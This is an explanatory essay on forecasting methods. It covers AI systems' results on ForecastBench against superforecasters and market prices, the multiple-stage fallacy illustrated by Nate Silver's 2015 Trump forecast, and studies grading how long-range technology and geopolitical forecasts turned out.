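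ForecastBench's dataset questions usually have a long numerical history, so a system can calculate a base rate or a trend. Its market questions more often concern novel events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several systems matched the superforecasters' accuracy. AI had already matched them on dataset questions in May, and by July the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above them on market questions.

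The institute describes this as parity because the margins of error overlap substantially. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. It announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Another objection, from a reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, was that the benchmark compared single models with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of its members.

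Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and gets forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. Combining models like this, called *ensembling*, mainly reduces noise. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of people's forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise.

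How much averaging helps depends on whether the forecasts make the same mistakes. If $k$ forecasts each have error variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average's error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging five forecasts cuts the typical error by about a third when the correlation between their errors is 0.3, but only by 8% when it is 0.8. Developers therefore have a reason to combine models from different companies rather than ask one model five times.

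Many developers then *recalibrate* the combined forecast, using past questions to fit a correction. A common version, called Platt scaling, changes the log-odds of the forecast $p$ to

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

With $b=0$, a value of $a$ below 1 pulls forecasts toward 50%, and a value above 1 pushes them toward 0% or 100%. Mellers and colleagues report that the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm pushed the combined forecast toward 0% or 100%. Averaging can produce forecasts that are too cautious when people hold different information. For example, five independent facts that each double the odds raise a 10% base rate to 78%. If five forecasters each know only one of those facts, they will all forecast 18%, and the average will also be 18%.

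### Starting from a market price

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the site's price from ten days before their forecast is due. On a betting site, a price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens implies a 36% chance. Metaculus isn't a betting market, so its "price" is the combined forecast of its users. The superforecasters also had these prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

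In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis posted in August 2026, Dominus asked how many forecasters were more accurate than the market price. The benchmark scores each market question by subtracting the market's squared error from the forecaster's, so a forecaster who matches the market scores zero. For each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus repeatedly drew random samples of its questions to estimate how much its average score could vary by luck. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better.

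Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. They beat the market by 0.022 and 0.017 in Brier score, and each result would pass a significance test if it were the only one. Dominus argues that testing only these two is fair because other people had already singled them out. The argument is weaker for Cassi because the institute had singled it out for its high rank on market questions, and the August test probably reused much of the same evidence. The superforecasters' result comes from 57 questions that they all answered on one day in 2024.

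The analysis overstates its result when it opens by claiming that 442 entries scored worse than the price "they were handed". The benchmark compares forecasts with the price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the one it gives out and was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. When Dominus compared published scores with the older price, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying it. The finding that no entry reliably beat the market applies only to the newer price.

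The institute told Dominus that the newer price was the right standard because these systems can search for information up to the due date. Ten days of extra news should help a forecaster improve on an old price even without better judgment.

ForecastBench publishes market scores as a Brier Index, which is $100\times(1-\sqrt{\text{score}})$. Higher is better, and always forecasting 50% earns 50. These were the values in August 2026.

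| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The older price, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| The price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models provide the cleanest test, because the benchmark runs them on identical questions with and without the market price. They did barely better than forecasting 50% every time when they lacked the price, and far better when they had it. They would have done better still if they had not moved away from the price. These models lack the search tools that other entries use, so they had little new information to justify any move.

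### Why a price is not a base rate

These results are not evidence against adjusting a base rate, which leaves out everything particular to the case. A market price already includes the base rate, recent news and the adjustments of everyone who traded. If a market moves from 20% to 30% after a court ruling, a forecaster who starts from 30% and adds five points for the ruling counts it twice. A forecaster who starts from the historical frequency of 20% should make some adjustment for it.

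The price also averages many people's errors, so it is less noisy than one person's list of reasons. To improve on it, a forecaster needs information that the traders lack, or a reason to think that they misread what they have. *Not So Fast*, a reply to the parity announcement by Good Judgment, gives examples of such misreading. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, markets swung toward the view that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment's superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. But the company sells superforecasts and picked the example itself, and the ForecastBench scores show that such departures from the market rarely improve accuracy across many questions.

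Dominus found that forecasters trailed the market's accuracy least when its price was near 50%. About half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where traders were nearly certain and any large move away from the price was likely to be a mistake. Most questions about a technology decades away have no well-informed price, so forecasters have more to gain from adjusting but can't use a price to check whether they have adjusted too far.

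## Splitting a forecast into a chain of steps

Cassi's forecasting system breaks each question into smaller ones, a method called *decomposition*. People who forecast distant technologies often do the same. They list the things that must happen first, give each a probability and multiply the probabilities together. Joseph Carlsmith's argument about the risk of an AI catastrophe has this form, as does a ten-step estimate of when AGI will arrive.

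### The product rule

Suppose a new battery will reach the market only if a prototype lasts long enough (A), a factory can make it cheaply (B) and carmakers buy it (C). The *product rule* gives the probability that all three happen:

$$P(A,B,C)=P(A)\times P(B\mid A)\times P(C\mid A,B)$$

The vertical bar means "given", so each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If a forecaster gives 80% to A, 50% to B given A, and 70% to C given both, the battery has a 28% chance. The rule holds for any events, in any order.

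Small differences between step estimates compound quickly:

| Probability of each step | Three steps | Six steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 12% | 3% |

A forecaster could easily hesitate between 0.8 and 0.9 for the probability of a single step. In a chain of six steps rated 0.9, lowering one to 0.8 takes the forecast from 53% to 47%, but lowering all six takes it to 26%. As in a stack of adjustments, a general tendency to rate steps too low produces errors that compound instead of cancelling out.

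### Trump's six stages of doom

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver's article listed six stages that Trump had to survive. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* names them as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and multiplying six 50% chances together gives about 1.6%.

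Silver raised his estimate as Trump kept leading the polls. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes it as 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December and 12% to 13% in early January. By late March Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the remaining two, while prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance of the nomination, which he won.

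One result can't show that 2% was wrong, but Silver came to think it was too low. MetaFilter's *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as writing that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. He did not use a statistical model to get the 2%. Morris's *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (2016) reports that he thought there was too little data for one, since the modern nomination process dates only from 1972.

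Silver did have a small reference class, though. According to a reader's comment below Wang (2016), *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, he counted six to eight earlier candidates he considered similar to Trump, all of whom had lost. Laplace's rule turns six failures into a 1 in 8 chance of success for the next candidate, and eight into 1 in 10. So a crude base rate gave Trump at least five times the chance that the six stages did. Wang, who had relied on polls alone, distrusted Silver's revised estimate. He thought it was high enough to reduce Silver's embarrassment and low enough to keep his credibility, and he doubted that Silver would have made the revision if Trump had lost.

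Yudkowsky used the example to name the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a number that is too small. He argued that this happens because people don't condition each probability on the earlier stages having happened, are reluctant to give high probabilities, and neglect other routes to the outcome.

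### Failing to condition

A candidate who has survived four stages probably has strengths that the forecaster doubted at the start. Yudkowsky guessed that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the next spring, instead of a Trump who had already beaten most of his rivals.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with an 80% chance of passing each stage, or a weak one, with a 20% chance. His chance of passing the first stage is then 50%, the figure Silver used. But a candidate who passes is more likely to be strong, so his chance of passing the second stage rises to 68%, the third to 76% and each later stage to about 80%. His chance of passing all six is 13%, eight times Silver's figure. Once he has passed four stages, his chance of passing both of the last two is 64%.

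Forecasters who know the product rule can still make this mistake, because people change their estimates less when they suppose that something is true than when they learn it. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, found this in three experiments. By the rules of probability, supposing that B is true should change your estimate of A exactly as much as learning it. Someone who writes down a whole chain in advance has to suppose every step, so their later estimates will tend to stay too close to where they started.

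The gap between Silver's 25% and the market's 75% probably overstates the mistake, because by March traders knew not only that Trump had passed four stages but also by how much he had won and who had dropped out. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* points out that success at one stage of a campaign can also reduce the odds at the next, as when a front-runner's victories unite the opposition. A forecaster who ignores this effect will get a product that is too high.

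### Reluctance to give high numbers

The market's 75% for the last two stages corresponds to roughly 90% for one and 80% for the other. Yudkowsky remarked how overconfident those numbers would have sounded without a market behind them, especially to readers who know that people are often wrong when they claim to be 90% sure. For a six-step chain to have a 75% chance overall, its steps must average about 95% each, and the steps of a ten-step chain must average about 97%. A forecaster who refuses to go above 90% for any step can't give a six-step chain more than 53% or a ten-step chain more than 35%.

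People can be too willing to give high probabilities. In an experiment reported in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), participants picked the more common of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right. Almost a quarter of the odds were higher than 100 to 1. When participants gave odds of exactly 100 to 1, or about 99%, they were right only 73% of the time. If a forecaster gave each of six steps a 99% probability when the correct figure was 73%, the estimate for the whole chain would be 94% instead of 15%.

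So the bias depends on the task. People can feel certain of quiz answers, but steps in an uncertain future feel more like coin tosses, and Silver's 50% for every stage looks like a default. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) shows how to spot such a default without hindsight. All 17 candidates had to attract attention, survive scrutiny, win early states and collect delegates. If each had a 1.6% chance, their chances would add up to only 27%, even though one of them had to win. Trump was ahead in the polls, which weakens the possible reply that he faced unusual obstacles and the others deserved better than 50% at each stage.

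The number of stages was also arbitrary. At 50% each, four stages would have given Trump a 6% chance, and eight would have given him 0.4%. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more stages.

### Neglecting other routes

Multiplying the steps gives the probability that everything on the list happens. The outcome may happen without some of them:

$$P(\text{outcome})=P(\text{all steps happen, then the outcome})+P(\text{outcome, though some step fails})$$

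Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight in the sixth. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning enough delegates outright, and a 30% chance of winning a contested convention otherwise. The chance of the nomination is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 79%. Treating the convention fight as a required step would give 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%.

Yudkowsky didn't think this error had mattered much in Silver's case. The worst example of the fallacy he gave was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's list of about thirty things that could go wrong with cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had left out other routes to revival because they were all much less likely than the main one. For example, he put the chance of physically reviving the frozen body at under 0.1%.

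### The case for splitting

Kaufman also replied that his probabilities had been conditional all along, as a footnote in his original post explained. He thinks splitting is probably a good method in general, because it makes forecasters think through the steps and helps counter the tendency to plan as if nothing will go wrong. His example of success is the *conversion funnel*, which businesses use to estimate how many people will get through a series of steps. If 20% of a shop's visitors put something in the basket, half of those go to the checkout and 60% of those pay, then 6% of visitors buy. Kaufman says such estimates do much better than guessing the overall rate.

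But a shop can measure each of these rates among the people who completed the previous step, so the conditioning is already done. Nobody has a count of people who were successfully frozen and then failed to be revived. A defense of Yudkowsky, posted below a repost of his argument, gives an example of the difficulty. Under Kaufman's numbers, the chance that the freezing and storage would go well was only about 3%. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would change most of the later estimates. Kaufman accepts that conditioning is hard and that people should therefore take such predictions less seriously.

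Someone who doesn't split a claim into steps can make the opposite mistake. Suppose a forecaster gives the battery a 50% chance of reaching the market because the story sounds reasonable. If the story has four necessary steps, their probabilities must average about 84%. The forecaster may well believe that, but anyone who hears only "50%" can't see the assumption. Kahneman and Tversky's building planners made this mistake by overlooking how many unlikely mishaps could each delay the work.

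Silver's forecast and the cryonics list aren't enough to show whether splitting usually helps. Nobody yet knows how cryonics will turn out, and Kaufman ended his reply by asking for more examples.

### Many routes to one outcome

Splitting can also make a forecast too high. Suppose an accident could happen in any of ten independent ways. The chance of at least one is one minus the chance that all ten fail to occur:

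$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

If there are ten independent routes to an outcome, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% if each has a 2% chance and 65% if each has a 10% chance. Few people can tell a 2% chance from a 10% chance by introspection, and a forecaster who feels that anything under 10% is overconfident will end up with a total of at least 65%, whatever the true chances are. This is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and a motivated pessimist can make the total as large as they like by listing more routes.

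People tend to overestimate how often rare events happen. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, participants learned how many Americans die in motor accidents each year and then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. On average, they estimated 183 deaths a year from botulism, a kind of food poisoning, when the actual figure was 2, and 564 from tornadoes, when it was 99. They greatly underestimated deaths from common causes such as stroke.

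Dependence lowers this total, though it usually raises the product in a chain. Suppose each of the ten accidents has a 10% chance, but all would come from the same design flaw, so that they happen together or not at all. The chance of at least one accident is then still 10%.

### How the list changes the answer

The way a question is split affects people's estimates even when no probabilities are multiplied. Tversky and Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. They found that an event's judged probability rises when the event is "unpacked" into specific possibilities and falls when its alternative is unpacked. The probabilities of the parts also tend to add up to more than the probability of the whole. For example, someone might give 30% to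 "the battery fails for technical reasons" but 15% to each of three separate technical failures, for a total of 45%.

When forecasters write out the steps an outcome requires, they also list the ways it could fail to happen. This may make the outcome seem less likely to them even before they multiply any probabilities.

People also pay too little attention to what a list leaves out. In Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), *Fault trees*, students saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and estimated the share of failures due to each. Students who saw the full diagram attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram without those three branches, so they should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience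 did little better, giving 21.5% when the full diagram implied 44%. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, also describe this shortfall and test several explanations for it.

A forecaster who lists five routes to a disaster plus "other" will probably underestimate "other" and overestimate the five listed routes. Splitting one branch of the diagram in two also made that branch seem more important, although adding detail to the whole diagram had only small effects.

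### When splitting improves an estimate

The best experiments on accuracy tested estimates of quantities rather than probabilities. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) gave 280 people ten quantities to estimate. Some guessed each answer directly, and others estimated several parts that the researchers then multiplied. The table shows the typical factor by which the answers were wrong, where 1 is perfect.

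| Quantity | Direct guess | Multiplied parts |
|---|---|---|
| US auto accidents per year | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.71 | 6.92 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Athletic shoes made per year | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Men's pants made per year | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.89 | 46.77 |
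| Circumference of a half-dollar in inches | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.23 | 1.35 |

Splitting helped with five of the six quantities in the millions or billions and hurt with three of the four small ones. For the large quantities, dividing the error factor without splitting by the error factor with it gives a median gain of about fourfold. MacGregor and Armstrong call the gain about 20-fold, but that figure is the median difference between the two factors.

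The failures match their account of when splitting should work. The parts have to be easier to estimate than the whole, and their errors must not all be in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, the product is 44% too high. For Argentine immigrants, people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the total, so multiplying the estimates only compounded the errors.

MacGregor and Armstrong did not test probabilities, but they suggest that very small ones are extreme in the same sense as very large numbers. Their example is the 1 in 100 million chance of dying from botulism next year. Splitting might help with a chance like that if people know something about how often food is contaminated and how often the poisoning kills. It is less likely to help with a probability between 10% and 90% when every part is as much of a guess as the whole, as in many technology forecasts.

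### The mean and median of a product

Even when forecasters condition each step correctly on the earlier ones, they are uncertain about its probability, and how they summarize that uncertainty changes the result. Suppose a forecaster thinks each of six steps has a probability of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, all equally likely. Using 0.7 for every step gives a 12% probability for the whole chain. If the uncertainty about each step is independent, the mean of the product is also 12%, but its median is 9.9%. The median is lower because a few combinations with many high values pull up the mean.

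The uncertainty is often shared, however. The forecaster may suspect that the whole project is either easier or harder than it looks. If the steps are all 0.5, all 0.7 or all 0.9 together, the probability of completing the chain is 1.6%, 12% or 53%. The median is 12%, but the mean is 22%. For two uncertain steps $X$ and $Y$, the rule is

$$E[XY]=E[X]\,E[Y]+\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

where $E$ is the mean and the covariance $\mathrm{Cov}$ is positive if the two tend to be high together. The invented Trump example works the same way with two values, 0.2 and 0.8.

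The mean, 22%, is the right probability for the event. Across many forecasts like this one, the event would happen 22% of the time, so a forecast of 22% has the best expected Brier score. The median is the value in the middle of the forecaster's uncertainty.

When several people estimate the steps in a chain, the forecast depends on how their answers are combined. Suppose that, in a six-step chain, one expert gives every step a probability of 0.5, another 0.7 and a third 0.9. Multiplying the median answer for each step gives 12%, while multiplying each expert's steps and then averaging the three products gives 22%. Publishing only the 12% hides that the third expert thinks the outcome is more likely than not. A panel should therefore report each member's final product and explain how it combines them.

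### Checking a chain

A forecaster can condition each step on the earlier ones by first writing down what is assumed to have happened so far and the most likely reason for it. For the battery, the note before the third step might be "the prototype lasts and a factory makes it cheaply, probably because the chemistry is simpler than we thought". Carmakers are more likely to buy that battery than the one the forecaster first imagined.

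Another check is to recompute the forecast with fewer steps. Six steps at 0.7 give 12%, which implies a 34% chance for each half of the chain. If the forecaster instead judges each half directly at 60%, the total becomes 36%. The longer chain deserves more trust if the forecaster has evidence about the small steps, such as measured failure rates. Otherwise the forecast should give the whole range from 12% to 36%, because the result depends mostly on the choice of steps.

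The forecaster can also estimate the chance that the technology won't arrive, but this needs its own chain. *Support Theory* found that people's answers to a question and its exact opposite add up to about 100%, so a forecaster who just asked "how likely is it that this won't happen?" would subtract the first estimate from 100%. Suppose a technology fails to arrive by 2050 only if all four of the groups working on it fail, and the forecaster gives each failure a 70% chance, given the earlier ones. The chance that all four fail is 24%, which implies a 76% chance of arrival. If the original six-step chain gave arrival a 12% chance, the two estimates can't both be right, and the forecaster has to find out which steps in either chain were too low.

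## How long-run technology forecasts have turned out

Most forecasting tournament questions close within months, so they can't be used to measure accuracy over twenty or thirty years. Researchers have instead collected predictions from old books and official reports and checked which ones came true. The success rates they report range from 14% to 76%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted as a success.

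### Five collections of old forecasts

The two largest collections of graded forecasts come from the same firm of analysts. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) graded about 300 forecasts for the US Department of Defense. They counted a forecast as correct if its error was no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast that a technology would arrive in 2000 was correct if the technology arrived between 1997 and 2003.

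Open Philanthropy then funded a follow-up on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers 769 forecasts extracted from 16 reports on population, the economy, energy, technology and other subjects. The team could check 435 of them and applied the same 30% rule.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) graded the 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in their 1967 book *The Year 2000* as very likely before the end of the century. Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-grade scale from "Bingo" down to "What were they thinking?", and a forecast passed if its average rating fell in the top two grades.

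*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) took 81 predictions for 2020 from works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the predictions. The paper also cites Parente and Anderson-Parente, who found that 13 of 18 predictions from a 1981 exercise on the future of mental health care were right after thirty years. Coin flips would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time.

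| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | Test of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | about 300 | up to 10 | within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | (same collection) | over 10 | same | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | same | 35% |
| Albright | 100 | 33 | average of eight ratings | about 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–29 | available by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
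| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 | 30 | right or wrong | 72% |

### Why the rates differ so much

The military forecasts had an easier test to pass. A technology counted if it was available anywhere in the world by 2020, so one that appeared in 1999 was a success, while under the 30% rule it could have failed for arriving too early. A prototype that had passed its qualification tests, an experimental deployment or a product on sale was enough, even if the technology wasn't in wide use. Judges could also give half marks to a prediction that was half right.

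Kott and Perconti also dropped statements that were too vague to judge and removed the caveats from the rest, so that "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". Even within this one study, the result depends on the measure. The average grade was 0.76, but 81% of the forecasts were at least half right, and 89% pointed to an area of research that was still active and promising. The grades may be slightly low, because the judges finished by July 2018 and a few technologies may have arrived before the forecast period ended. Kott and Perconti repeated the figure of "76% or better" for a NATO audience in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025).

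The studies also differ on whether longer-range forecasts are less accurate. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell steeply beyond ten years. Mullins found no such fall, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty years and 36% beyond that. The 30% rule helps to explain the flat result, because the permitted error grows with the length of the forecast. A ten-year forecast can miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine, so the success rate can stay the same while errors in years triple. Also, more than two-thirds of the forecasts in the later collection were about subjects other than technology, such as population, which changes slowly.

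### Trends against expert opinion

Mullins sorted the 435 forecasts by method. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 38% for models, 30% for scenarios, and 16% for asking experts. This looks like good evidence for extending a trend without adjusting it.

Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a 1964 study by the research organization RAND. The trend forecasts came from three documents, and half of their successes came from a NASA report on space, whose forecasts were right 68% of the time. Without that report, trend forecasts succeeded about 37% of the time, no more often than forecasts from models. The gap in accuracy between trend and expert forecasts may therefore partly reflect which subjects each document covered and how carefully its writers worked.

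In the study's figures, uninformed guessing succeeded 21% of the time and expert opinion 17%, which contradicts the summary's claim that every method beat guessing. The difference is small enough to be luck, so it doesn't show that experts did worse than chance, and it gives no reason to think they did better.

### Computers and everything else

About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication came true, but less than half did in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Kott and Perconti found an average grade of 0.87 for forecasts about sensing, computing and communications, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and armor. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts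 about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest.

Albright attributes this to trends already visible in 1967, when computing had been getting cheaper and more capable for years. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay draws nearly the opposite lesson, that Kahn and Wiener went wrong by projecting the past pace of change into the future. New materials, transport and medicines advanced quickly before 1966, but afterwards they advanced less than that pace implied. Electronics was the only field where the same method would have predicted too little progress.

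The trend in computing was a measured fall in cost, while "the pace of change in transport" is more of an impression. But measured trends can also stop, as the rise in processor speeds did in 2004 and the rise in airliner speeds did after several decades. Albright's advice to look for sustained trends is sound, but forecasters in 1967 could not see as easily as he could in 2002 which trends would last.

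Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, rejected a milder reading, in which they meant only that each innovation had a good chance. The book separately lists "less likely" innovations with chances of roughly 17% to 83%, so he reasoned that those on the main list must have had higher chances. If they gave every item 90% and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item 50%.

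### Forecasts that nobody can score

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that we can learn little from the record of past long-range forecasts. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. A 1964 study predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a machine that beats people at chess but can do nothing else would qualify. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, the graders found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

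Old forecasts rarely include probabilities, so nobody can check whether the forecasters were calibrated. They also usually have no simple forecast to be compared with, such as an extended trend or a poll of educated people taken at the time. A list of easy predictions can therefore score better than a list of hard ones by a more skilled forecaster. Experts and superforecasters did give probabilities in their 2022 forecasts about AI and climate technology, but only the shortest-range ones have come due.

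Muehlhauser was disappointed even with the study that Open Philanthropy funded. The graders treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 report had said that in 1985 NASA's deep-space stations would each have two 64-meter antennas and one 26-meter antenna. The graders marked this wrong by 13 years because the stations had matched that description since 1972. Another forecast put the employment rate of Canadian women in 1990 at 55.2%. The actual rate was 58.5%, and the graders marked the forecast wrong because the rate had reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser also found the 21% benchmark for guessing unconvincing, and he advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

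### Famous survivors and generous graders

Researchers can grade only the forecasts that someone kept, and people tend to keep and reprint the impressive ones. Suppose 100 writers each make ten predictions, each with a 30% chance of coming true. By luck alone, about one writer will get seven or more right, and that is the writer newspapers will rediscover decades later. The press did much the same with Isaac Asimov's 1964 article about the world of 2014.

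The scores also leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this a serious gap in their own work, because failing to foresee a weapon harms an army at least as much as expecting one that never comes. A forecaster could score 100% on their test by predicting one near-certain invention and missing everything else.

Two writers who checked futurists' predictions reached very different verdicts. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called the record of three science fiction writers "fine", though he added that no clear benchmark separates a fine record from a bad one. He judged that Isaac Asimov got about half of his predictions right, including some that were far from obvious. Arthur C. Clarke had a similar rate with less impressive successes, and Robert Heinlein was closer to 35%. The programmer Dan Luu scored a different group. He put the physicist Michio Kaku's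 accuracy at 3%, found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score, and thought that Buckminster Fuller and Jacque Fresco had done very badly on the few predictions that could be judged.

According to Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, Luu concluded that futurists' overall record is quite bad, and that this counts against current attempts to predict what problems humanity will face decades from now. Karnofsky and Luu partly disagree because they examined different people, but vague predictions also leave plenty of room for disagreement about the same person. For example, if nine of thirty predictions are clearly right, twelve clearly wrong and nine debatable, a strict grader would report 30% accuracy and a generous one 60%.

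Luu blames the futurists' failures on "panacea thinking", such as Kaku's belief that quantum physics, computers and biotechnology would solve almost any problem. These futurists carried one large idea too far, so their records are little evidence about forecasters who start from a base rate and make a dozen small changes.

### Probabilities over 25 years

The best long-run evidence with actual probabilities comes from world politics. Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, after the last questions came due in 2022. The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale,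 where lower is better.

| Questions | Always "no change" | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

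The base rate is hard to beat here because the researchers calculated it from the actual outcomes, which nobody could have known in advance. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was still half that of the base rate. On average, they had given a 72% chance to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't, while non-specialists had given 52% and 13%.

Specialists on borders had no advantage over other people. Error also grew faster on the border questions, by about 0.005 a year compared with 0.002 on the nuclear questions. Both groups beat the base rate on borders by about a third at 5 and 10 years but by only about an eighth at 25 years, when knowledge of the particular case helped much less.

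One forecaster's reasoning in 1997 shows what a useful adjustment can look like. The forecaster wrote that many states could build a nuclear bomb but strong forces deterred most of them. The exceptions were India and Pakistan, which were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and North Korea, which was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues infer from the pattern of forecasts that specialists widely shared this view and outsiders did not. A few facts about particular countries moved some of the forecaster's probabilities a long way and left most near zero. But the researchers didn't record how many considerations each person used, so they can't say whether people who used more did worse.

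Forecasters also had trouble extending a short-run probability to a longer period. If the chance is 10% in each five-year period, independent of the others, it is 41% over 25 years.

Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave lower probabilities for the longer periods than this calculation implies. They may have stayed too close to their first number or expected the risk to fall. The nuclear specialists came closest to the calculated values.

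The study has serious limits. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. The results also depend on the one history that occurred. On average, the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, while the others gave 13%. If a war had broken out in that decade, the specialists would have scored worse than the others on the 10-year and 25-year war questions combined (0.85 against 0.73).

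### Experts and trends in the cost of energy

Technology costs allow a closer test of judgment against extrapolation because companies and agencies record them every year. Meng, Way and colleagues compared experts' predictions for energy technologies with what simple models would have predicted from the data available at the time (*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, 2021). The models assumed that costs would keep falling as they had before, either with time or with the total amount produced. Overall, the models' predictions were closer to actual 2019 costs than the experts' were.

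Both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology, so adjusting the trend forecasts toward faster progress would have improved them. The experts could have predicted faster progress and knew about the policies that would help cause it, yet their forecasts were less accurate than the trend forecasts.

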